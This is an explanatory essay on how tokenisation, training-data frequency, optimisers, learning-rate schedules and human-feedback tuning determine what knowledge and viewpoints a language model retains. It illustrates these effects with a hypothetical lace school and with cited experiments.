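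All 50 lines sloped downwards, so higher fertility went with lower accuracy. The slope was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. Fertility explained between 24% and 52% of the variation in accuracy in the 24 significant cases, but less than 10% in 14 of the other 26. The steepest slope was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where accuracy was 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word.

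Ten of the 12 results that survived the correction came from four smaller open models. For GPT-4o, only one of the five slopes was significant, and it did not survive the correction. This fits Somide's finding of no correlation between premium and accuracy for the same model across 15 African languages (r = 0.04). GPT-4o scored 59% in Amharic, which had by far the highest premium of the 15, and 37% in Wolof, which had a low premium. Somide attributes the difference to the training data having a fair amount of Amharic and very little Wolof.

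Lundin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. A language with little text online tends to have both high fertility and little training data, so a correlation cannot show which one lowers accuracy. Putting both into a single regression is one way to separate their effects. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this for two measures of a model's internal "assistant" pattern in different languages. A language's share of Common Crawl helped to predict both measures, while fertility helped to predict only one. But both measures describe a model's internal state, so they are weak evidence about how many facts it knows.

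### Following a dialect through the whole process

Dialects of English offer a cleaner comparison, because two texts can have the same meaning, the same script and nearly the same vocabulary. Yang collected pairs of texts, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and looked for differences at each stage of building and using a model. Some of the AAVE texts were tweets, and a rule-based program generated others. A separate model rated the pairs as very close in meaning.

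The tokenisers used only 0.07 more tokens per word on average for AAVE than for standard English, and they used fewer for Indian and Singaporean English than for the standard. Yet models lost about three percentage points of accuracy on reasoning problems when the question was in AAVE. They lost at most 1.2 points when Yang scrambled letters or translated the question into another language.

Yang tested whether the tokeniser caused the gap by giving nine models the same problems split into single characters. If the usual splitting were the cause, this should have closed the gap. Instead, the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. A simple classifier could also still identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal state at least 86% of the time.

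Yang next examined pretraining by comparing texts' gradients, the weight changes that would make the model predict each text better. The AAVE and standard versions of the same problem had less similar gradients than unrelated standard texts did. On a scale where 1 means changes in exactly the same direction, the paired versions averaged 0.35 and the unrelated texts 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text had about the same effect as switching dialect. On average, the models also gave the actual next token in AAVE texts a little over half the probability they gave it in standard texts.

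Yang concludes that dialect is harder for models to learn from. The gradients are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a model in pretraining learns to predict spellings as well as content, and two unrelated texts in standard English share many spellings that an AAVE version lacks. Yang also measured gradients in models that had already finished pretraining, so the gradients show what one more training step would do, and earlier steps may have been different.

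Post-training did not reliably correct the gap. Yang tested ten reward models, the programs that score answers in this phase, on the same problems and answers in both dialects. Eight had a significant preference, but they tended to favour standard English in problems about algorithms and AAVE in problems about logic and planning. When Yang gave the models individual word fragments, they scored those found only in AAVE text higher than those found only in standard text. One developer's reward model preferred standard English when built on a base model and AAVE when built on the instruction-tuned version.

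The last stage Yang examined was the finished model answering questions. AAVE questions produced internal states closer to those of the standard versions than almost any other alteration did, yet they caused the largest loss of accuracy. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage.

But the character test is limited as evidence about the tokeniser because Yang trained no models. The nine models had learned from text split in the usual way, and Yang changed the splitting only when they answered questions. Even if this change does not improve their answers, the usual splitting may still have limited what they learned during training.

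### Training with different tokenisers

To test the effect of tokenisation in five languages, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion weights each, with the same design, data sources and starting weights but different tokenisers. They then asked the models simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, both in clean form and with changes real users make, including typos, missing accents and Turkish typed on an English keyboard.

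The tokeniser clearly affected how robust the models were. The changes cut accuracy by an average of 17% with the best tokeniser, TokenMonster, and by 22% to 27% with the others. TokenMonster has a small vocabulary learned only from English, and Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it did well because it splits a given word more consistently. Its model did worse on the clean questions, however. Noise such as typos did more damage in the other four languages (21%) than in English (15%). A model with seven billion weights was only slightly more robust than one with 300 million.

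This is causal evidence about robustness, but we can learn little from it about rare subjects. Altıntaş and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most of the models could answer. Each of the four other languages also had 15 billion tokens of training text, far more than most languages get.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran a larger experiment that included languages with less training data. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, they trained 123 models with 54 tokenisers and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. Changing the tokeniser measurably affected predictions in every language, and the effect tended to be larger where training data was scarce. In all 31 languages, predictions were worse when the language was left out of the tokeniser's sample.

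Even so, 99.4% of the variation in the scores was between languages, and only 0.6% was between tokenisers within a language. The amount of training data cannot explain all of the variation between languages, because the score is an average per byte and so partly reflects the scripts themselves.

Meister and colleagues also tried to help the languages with the least data by giving them a larger share of the tokeniser's sample. This made predictions in those languages worse. Tamil received the largest share and its predictions worsened the most, although by only about half as much when the models saw each document only once. This is probably because a model needs examples of each new token to learn how to use it, and there was too little Tamil text to supply them.

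The tokeniser can also affect which words a model produces. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens in a ranked order and stops at an arbitrary point, so words just inside the vocabulary closely resemble words just outside it. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to isolate the effect of being a single token. Being a single token made a word about 17 times as probable in a small English model. In a model with 850 million weights, it made a word about 2.7 times as probable, and the effect did not shrink as training went on. If much larger models behave the same way, a name split into several tokens will come up less often than an equally familiar name that is one token. This could partly explain why a model does not mention a subject by default even though it has retained it.

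### Fairer tokenisers and what they cost

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes one step of the usual method. It joins the pair that most shortens text in whichever language is currently compressed least, rather than the most frequent pair overall. This reduced a standard measure of inequality between languages by up to 89%, but made text slightly longer overall.

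Another remedy is to drop the learned vocabulary and train on bytes. Languages then no longer depend on being in the tokeniser's sample, but every text becomes a much longer sequence. Languages are still not treated equally, because many non-Latin scripts need more bytes for the same content, as *MoTo* (2026) points out.

*Equity with Efficiency* (2026) compares several such methods by training models of 1.5 billion weights for 11 Southeast Asian languages. Parity-aware encoding balanced fairness and efficiency well. A method that encodes meaningful parts of words as bytes did best on reasoning but needed more computation. The Byte Latent Transformer, which groups bytes as it processes text, did worse than the others, possibly because it needed more training text.

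A third approach gives each language its own small tokeniser inside a larger one. In *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026), these came within 4% of the efficiency of tokenisers made for a single language.

*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reviews controlled experiments that disagree on whether encoding text in fewer tokens makes a model better. In one, models did better when the tokeniser compressed text more. In another, the tokeniser that used the fewest tokens had no advantage. Meister and colleagues offer a partial explanation. At a fixed training budget, a tokeniser that compresses text more lets the model train on more text. Once they adjusted for the amount of text, most of the link between compression and performance disappeared.

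### Cost and knowledge

Tokenisers provably make some languages more expensive to use. Anyone can check this by counting the tokens in a translated sentence, and a user cannot reduce that number by writing a better prompt.

The evidence that tokenisers decide what a model knows is much weaker. A filter can remove a subject, whereas most current tokenisers can encode any text by falling back on bytes, however inefficiently. One exception is the tokeniser of Google's T5, which cannot represent curly brackets, making T5 models a poor fit for many programming languages. But a model can learn about Orlenz even when the name is split into six letters, provided enough pages mention it. Giving the name its own token would not help if no pages did. Tokenisation mainly affects knowledge by worsening a shortage of data, either because a fixed budget covers less text or because words are split in ways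 that are harder to learn from.

None of these experiments measured viewpoints. A tokeniser, like a filter, can do little to favour one side of a dispute unless the two sides write in different languages or dialects.

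## The case that frequency and the optimiser decide

How many pages a subject needs to be represented in a model depends on how training changes the weights. A subject that comes up constantly keeps getting updates, but if a subject comes up only twice, later batches on other subjects may undo both of its updates. The finished model can therefore contain no information about the lace school at Orlenz even though nobody judged its pages. Those who consider this stage decisive argue that much of the selection is a by-product of the calculations that update the weights.

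### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when ten documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

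Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered with the background text in front of them, and found that they did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice on C4, the second time without the documents behind a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many documents. It hardly changed on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. The retraining is good evidence that the documents made the difference. The document counts are rough, though, because only a third of the counted documents in a sample the team read contained enough information to answer the question.

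They also ranked the questions by document count in five training collections, including C4, the Pile and Wikipedia. The rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This counts against the curation case, because developers had built the collections in different ways. It suggests that how much people write about something matters more than how developers filter the text. But most of the questions were about facts mentioned in between a hundred and a hundred thousand documents, so a filter could remove every page about a lace school without changing these rankings.

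Kandpal and colleagues estimated, from the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes, that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts. Newer models probably do better than that trend predicted, since Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored many facts from little-read Wikipedia pages.

### The point at which a model starts to learn

BLOOM's improvement looks gradual when averaged over many kinds of question, but the change can be abrupt when all the facts are alike. For *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented 1.28 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed their biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of its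 training text. At 40%, it answered 80% of the questions about them correctly.

Below the threshold, longer training barely helped. A model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of 320,000 biographies, even though they made up 20% of its training data and each appeared about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Training lowers a model's average error over all its text, so a model with little capacity does best to store whatever reduces that error most. Common patterns in web text help on nearly every page, whereas a biography helps only when that person comes up. Until the biographies appear often enough to reduce the error more than other uses of the same capacity, the model does best to ignore them all. Because the invented people appear equally often, the model starts to learn all their biographies at about the same time.

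On this account, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall as the model grows. This threshold is proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1), where *M* is the model's size and α measures how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern for real facts in PopQA with the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency.

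The biographies were about 100 tokens long, so the 410-million-weight model needed each person's biography to appear about once every 320 to 430 million tokens. Forty pages about the lace school, spread over the 15.1 trillion tokens that trained the largest K2-Horizon model, would appear once every 380 billion tokens, about a thousand times less often. If the measured exponent held that far, a model would need 150 to 190 billion weights to learn when the school closed. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the small models used to fit the exponent, and because real pages are much less uniform than the biographies.

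Deleting facts can therefore increase the number a model learns. Gu and colleagues removed half the invented people but kept the biographies' share of the text the same, so each remaining person came up twice as often. The 410-million-weight model's accuracy on questions about the full set rose from nearly zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the people, accuracy was still nearly zero. With real Wikipedia biographies, halving the set quadrupled the number of facts learned. Adding very short summaries, with only a name, birth date and occupation, multiplied it by up to 20.

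Gu and colleagues also warn against using small models to choose a data mixture, which is how the K2 Team chose its own. A small model may be below the threshold for learning a subject that a large one would learn, so the trial would wrongly make text about the subject look worthless.

### Copies, dilution and timing

Invented biographies that fill a third of the training text are far from normal practice. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, came closer to it by inserting texts into an ordinary web corpus. The insertions included book passages, biographies and test questions, and made up only 0.08% of the smaller of two corpora. Wei and colleagues chose at random how many copies of each text to insert, from none to 256. Random choice matters because in ordinary training data, texts with many copies also differ from others in other ways.

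Researchers trained models with one billion and eight billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a text better when the training data contained more copies of it, and the larger models needed fewer copies. But with the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the text less well. Adding text about other things can therefore weaken what a model retains about a subject, even if developers remove nothing about that subject.

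Wei and colleagues expected the models to remember passages from popular books better than those from obscure ones, since the rest of the corpus probably discusses popular books more. The one-billion-weight model showed no noticeable difference and the eight-billion-weight model only a slight one. Recall depended instead on how often the passage itself appeared. But this test concerned exact wording, and discussion elsewhere may help more with facts about a book.

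When Wei and colleagues gave the eight-billion-weight model only a person's name, it recalled details better after training on many paraphrases of the person's biography than after training on many exact copies. A model may therefore learn more from forty different memoirs of the lace school than from forty copies of one memoir.

Timing also had a large effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led the model to retain more than spreading the copies throughout training did.

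### How one grid of weights stores many facts

The choice of optimiser can also affect how well a model learns rare facts. In a simple picture of how a model stores a fact, a phrase such as "the United Nations headquarters is located in" becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and so does the answer, "New York City". A matrix, or grid of weights, turns the first vector into the second.

Call the vector for the question *s* and the vector for the answer *o*. Their outer product, written *os*ᵀ, is a grid in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of *o* multiplied by the *j*th number of *s*. Adding the outer products of several facts stores them all in one matrix:

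*W* = *o*₁*s*₁ᵀ + *o*₂*s*₂ᵀ + *o*₃*s*₃ᵀ + …

If the question vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), multiplying *W* by *s*₁ gives exactly *o*₁, with no interference from the other facts. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked 3,000 facts in a Llama 3 model and found that the average angle between their vectors was close to 90 degrees.

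Now suppose that *W* starts at zero, and that the training text contains one fact 1,000 times and another once. If the model's error is the squared distance between its answer and the right one, the gradient calls for this change:

1,000 *o*₁*s*₁ᵀ + 1 *o*₂*s*₂ᵀ

Plain gradient descent multiplies this change by a small number, the learning rate, so it moves the matrix 1,000 times as far towards the common fact as towards the rare one.

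Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, first rewrites the change as a sum of outer products in perpendicular directions. The strength of each direction is its singular value. Here the singular values are 1,000 and 1. Muon sets both to 1, so the two facts move equally far. (In practice it uses a quick approximation, and it works on a running total of recent gradients.)

Adam, long the usual choice for language models, adjusts each weight separately. It divides the average of a weight's recent gradients by their typical size, so that all the weights move by similar amounts. Wang and colleagues leave the averaging out of their proofs, and without it only the sign of each entry in the grid matters.

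Adam's result then depends on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the questions and answers. Suppose the common fact uses (1, 0) for both its question and its answer, and the rare fact uses (0, 1). The grid has 1,000 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Taking the sign of each entry turns both diagonal entries into 1, so the update moves both facts equally.

Suppose instead that the vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are also orthogonal. The grid now has 500.5 in both diagonal entries and 499.5 in the other two. All four are positive, so taking signs turns them all into 1. This erases the difference between 500.5 and 499.5, which was the only trace of the rare fact.

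| Optimiser | Separate vectors: movement towards common fact, rare fact | Overlapping vectors: movement towards common fact, rare fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1,000 and 1 | 1,000 and 1 |
| Adam, signs only | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for many facts, using the error measure that language models are trained with. After one step of Muon, the worst-learned fact is almost as well learned as the best, whatever the embeddings. With the simplified Adam, this holds for some embeddings, but others leave a large gap between the best- and worst-learned facts.

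The example overstates Muon's benefit because all 1,001 sightings are added up before a step is taken. In real training, the only page about a rare fact appears in one batch. Muon can even out the directions in that batch and a few recent ones, but it can't help the model learn a fact that last appeared 100,000 steps ago.

### Muon and Adam in training

Wang and colleagues tested the idea in a small language model with 160 million weights. After 10,000 steps, its validation loss, the average error on text held back from training, was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. The Muon model therefore gave the actual next token about 43% more probability on average (geometric mean).

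They then used Muon for only some of the weights. Earlier research had located stored facts in the feed-forward layers and in the attention weights that carry content between tokens. Using Muon only for those weights produced 94% of the improvement, while using it only for the attention weights that control how strongly tokens are linked produced 9%. This fits the idea that Muon helps models store facts, but a lower average error could come from learning common facts as well as rare ones.

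A question-answering test gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues invented more than 200,000 people and varied how often each one appeared in the training data, following a power law, so that a few appeared very often and most hardly ever did. Models trained with gradient descent, Adam or Muon all reached almost perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On those who appeared rarely, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

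Muon also trains models nearly twice as fast, so a developer might adopt it to save money and end up with a model that knows more about obscure people.

### Where a page falls in training

Developers also change the learning rate as training proceeds. A common schedule has three phases. In the warmup phase the rate rises from near zero, because large steps at the start can make training unstable. In the stable phase it stays level, and in the decay phase it falls, so that the noise of individual batches averages out. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a slightly more complicated schedule for a small model for European languages. Its developers raised the rate to 0.0025 over 6,000 steps, held it there for 40,000, and cut it to 0.0005 when progress slowed. They lowered it to zero over the last tenth of the 715,000 training steps.

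Other developers use a cosine schedule, a smooth curve that starts falling right after warmup. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, found that a straight line down to zero works better. One of their models reached a lower error with the straight line than with the usual cosine, using 60% less computing.

How far a page moves the model's weights depends on the learning rate when the model trains on it. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the rate as an implicit importance weight on each piece of text. Halfway through MiniLingua's last phase, the rate was a tenth of its peak, so a page at that point would have moved the weights about a tenth as far as it could have at the peak.

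However, the effect of a page seen early in training has longer to fade. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, measured this fading by adding the same batch at different points in training. The model's error on that batch dropped at once and then rose slowly, and by the end of training it was lower if the batch had come late. Their optimiser, AdEMAMix, forgets more slowly than Adam. Adam's usual settings give half the weight in its running average to about the last six gradients. AdEMAMix adds a second average that spreads half its weight over nearly 7,000 gradients.

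Some of the fading is built into AdamW, the most common version of Adam, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the shrinkage and *T* is the last step, the update from step *i* survives in the final weights multiplied by

η*ᵢ* × (1 − η*ᵢ*₊₁λ) × (1 − η*ᵢ*₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η*_T*λ)

The first term gives more weight to pages seen while the learning rate is high, and the other terms give more weight to pages seen late in training. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one part in 10,000, so an update's direct contribution halves about every 6,900 steps. A subject that keeps coming up gets new updates as the old ones fade, but a subject that appeared only once does not.

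Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, looked for the best position for data in training by testing finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. In one schedule, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The finished model had the lowest error on batches from shortly before the drop.

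To check that this was also the best place for valuable text, Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models, each with five billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of training. The model that received them just before the learning rate dropped predicted code best. When the rate instead fell steadily to zero, the best position was late in training but slightly before the end.

Developers often train on their best text last, and Luo and colleagues found that a falling learning rate wastes much of the benefit. They sorted 30 billion tokens of web text by a quality score and trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the worst text first and the best last. With a constant rate, this order clearly beat a random one. With a falling rate, the advantage shrank, and it shrank more when the rate fell for longer or to a lower level. They recovered much of the advantage by stopping the fall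 at about a third of the peak rate, or by keeping the rate constant and averaging the last few saved versions of the model. *Puro-2B* (2026), a recipe for training a small model on a tight budget, uses a version of the averaging method.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports on more than 250 training runs that tested where to put a limited supply of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout the last phase of training, models predicted mathematics better if developers introduced the text early and mixed it with web pages. Putting all the mathematics at the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics arrived and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the most effective decrease lasted for between 10% and 40% of the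 steps after the mathematics first appeared.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction in a model with only 100 million weights. Adding more curated text in the last tenth of training raised the model's scores under a warmup-stable-decay schedule but slightly lowered them under a cosine schedule.

Late in training, developers usually use text rich in mathematics, code and other carefully chosen material. The retired teacher's page is more likely to appear earlier, in the long stretch of ordinary web text. Developers usually shuffle that text, so chance determines whether the page appears at a point where the model will retain much of it. Someone who favours the curation case could fairly reply that choosing the late text is itself curation. But the learning-rate schedule determines how much a late position affects what the model retains, and developers choose the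 schedule to reduce the average error.

### Separate memory for rare knowledge

If training on unrelated text gradually erases rare facts, storing those facts in separate weights should protect them. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad groups by topic, split each group into 16, and repeated this until they had 65,536 small groups. Each group can have its own block of weights. Training on a document changes the main model and the blocks for that document's groups, but no others. When someone asks a question, the system adds only the relevant blocks to the main model.

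Pouransari and colleagues tested this by asking for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights answered correctly for only 17% of the least-mentioned fifth of elements in its training data. Adding memory blocks, which increased the weights in use by about 10%, raised this to 83%. Reduced forgetting may not explain the whole improvement, because the full set of blocks is much larger than the part in use and gives the system more room to store facts.

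A search tool is a more familiar remedy. Kandpal and colleagues found that models depended less on how often a fact appeared in training when they could look up a relevant document. But the search systems did slightly worse on rare facts, so frequency still had some effect.

### Real subjects and viewpoints

The evidence for frequency is strong, because retraining and random insertion experiments both show that it affects what a model retains. The evidence for the optimiser and its schedule is thinner. Wang and colleagues tested recall only on invented people, with a small model. The experiments on schedules used models with four billion weights or fewer and mostly measured prediction error and benchmark scores. None tested whether a different schedule would help a model retain knowledge of a lace school or a little-known poet. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and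 Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that failures on rare and cultural knowledge "remain poorly characterized".

Gu and colleagues also expect the sharp threshold to be harder to see in real collections. Wikipedia contains simple dates as well as complicated theories, and a model may need far more repetitions to learn some of them than others. Across a large body of varied text, the model would then improve gradually even if each fact had its own threshold.

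None of these experiments measured viewpoints, which frequency probably affects differently. Facts and opinions about the lace school both compete with other subjects for room in the weights, but an opinion also competes with the opposite opinion when the model chooses its next words. Suppose 35 of the forty pages praise the school and five condemn it. A model that had learned these pages well would make praise about seven times as probable as criticism. If the product always used the most probable wording, it would praise the school every time.

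## The case that human feedback decides which viewpoints are voiced

Even if pretraining leaves a model seven times as likely to praise the Orlenz lace school as to condemn it, post-training can reverse that ratio without adding any pages about lace. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people choose, and those people may object to child labour more than the local historians did. Those who consider this stage decisive accept that earlier stages limit what a model can write, but argue that feedback determines which of the available positions users read.

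### From raters' choices to a reward

RLHF usually starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, often a paid contractor, picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores any answer.

The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that a rater's choice depends on the gap between the two scores. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

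exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Developers adjust the scores until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. A high score therefore means that people tend to pick such answers, whether or not they are true.

Finally, developers train the language model to write answers with high scores. Pursuing the score alone could produce strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly, so they add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this step, which acts as the base model. Training maximises

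average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, base model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones. A larger β means a weaker penalty. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*

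### How a small majority becomes a large one

The best balance between reward and penalty has an exact formula. For any answer *y*,

new probability of *y* = base probability of *y* × exp(β × *r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of the top line over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B. The fitted gap between their scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.20 × β), or (55/45)^β. In the last column of the table, A condemns the lace school, B praises it, and the base model is seven times as likely to produce B as A.

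| β | Chance of A from an even base | Chance of A when the base favours B by 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 15% |
| 10 | 88% | 52% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |

If the base model gives two opposing views equally often, tuning with a β of 1 reproduces the raters' split. At a β of 20, a view that 45% of raters preferred appears in only 2% of answers. Tuning can also make the view preferred by a slight majority of raters the more common one in the model's answers, even when a large majority of web pages take the opposite view. This is the main argument that feedback decides which viewpoints are voiced.

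This loss of variety can occur even when the training algorithm works perfectly. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) showed that common settings make a single kind of answer the goal of training. Their summary of the paper gives a penalty strength of 0.001 as an example, which corresponds to a β of 1,000. At that setting, the 55–45 split would make A about 10⁸⁷ times as probable as B.

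According to the same summary, training leaves the ratio between two answers unchanged if their rewards are equal. If raters split evenly over the lace school, the model would keep praising it seven times as often, however weak the penalty. The proportions in the training text can therefore survive on questions that divide raters evenly or that raters never see.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty protects minority answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average reward, and the penalty only opposes it. The two claims are compatible, because an answer with a 2% probability is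 still possible, but most people who ask the question once will not see it.

The calculation is idealised. A reward model's score also depends on an answer's length and tone, which may matter more to raters than its stance, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum.

### What pooled choices add up to

Raters often disagree for reasons the reward model has no information about. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these reasons "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that helps US students apply to college. Most customers who rate its answers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly pleases the majority but badly harms the students who need the money.

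Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, the fitted reward ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the alternatives. This is not the same as majority rule. Suppose a model can praise the lace school, condemn it or give a mixed verdict, and that raters fall into two groups:

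| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Praise | Mixed | Condemnation |
| 40% | Mixed | Condemnation | Praise |

Praise beats each of the other answers by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 60%. The mixed verdict wins 40% of comparisons with praise and 100% of those with condemnation, so its average is 70% and it earns the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

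Now suppose the model never writes an outright condemnation, so raters only compare praise with the mixed verdict. Praise wins 60% to 40%. Condemnation was nobody's first choice, but including it among the candidates changed which answer earned the highest reward. Developers decide how to generate the candidates, so they can affect the outcome without influencing any rater's opinion.

A choice between two answers also doesn't record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such choices can always identify the answer that would benefit people most on average. They add that giving extra weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous too, and that raters may gain by misreporting what they prefer.

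### Who does the choosing

The raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian people with college degrees, according to OpenAI figures summarised in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023). Almost none were 65 or older. Anthropic's early raters were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, according to *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023).

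Researchers have since recruited more widely. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with details about who they are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, another dataset meant to bring a broader set of voices into training. The paper's experiments illustrate that the standard way of collecting choices cannot capture certain preferences. Recruiting different raters does not solve this problem by itself, because raters cannot express a preference for a viewpoint that neither answer contains. If both answers praise the lace school, for example, raters reward praise whichever one they choose.

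Language models now make many of the choices between responses that people used to make. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined four chat models, three of which were tuned on feedback from GPT-4. A model that judges consistently can hide people's disagreement entirely. If 55% of people prefer response A to response B, but the judging model picks A every time, the data show unanimous support for A. The best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores then rises from 0.20 to infinity, and only the developers' other settings keep it finite.

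*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes the "constitutions" and "model specs" in which developers publicly set out the values and behaviour they want their chatbots to have. Each is a single text written centrally by the developer. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, a model uses written principles to judge answers. Developers can name a viewpoint directly in the principles, which makes their choice easier to inspect than the pooled opinions of anonymous contractors. But the principles do not guarantee the result. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested had been trained with principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, and its answers were still closest to those of Americans and people in a few other, mostly Western, countries.

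### What the opinion surveys found

The best-known evidence comes from surveys that researchers gave to models in 2022 and 2023. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs these questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

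Their score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far apart two answers are. Suppose a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a group picks the first option and the model always picks the second, the answers are one step apart out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

OpenAI's davinci had only been through pretraining, while text-davinci-003 had also been through RLHF:

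| Americans who call themselves | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The later model was less like every one of these groups, and it moved furthest from conservatives, although people often cite these results as evidence that RLHF made models liberal. Santurkar and colleagues attributed much of this drop in similarity to the model's certainty. On a typical question, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, whereas even groups with a clear majority view contain dissenters. It expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which is far more uniform than Democrats' opinions. The calculation with β predicts this pattern, since a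 weak penalty makes the model express a common view almost exclusively.

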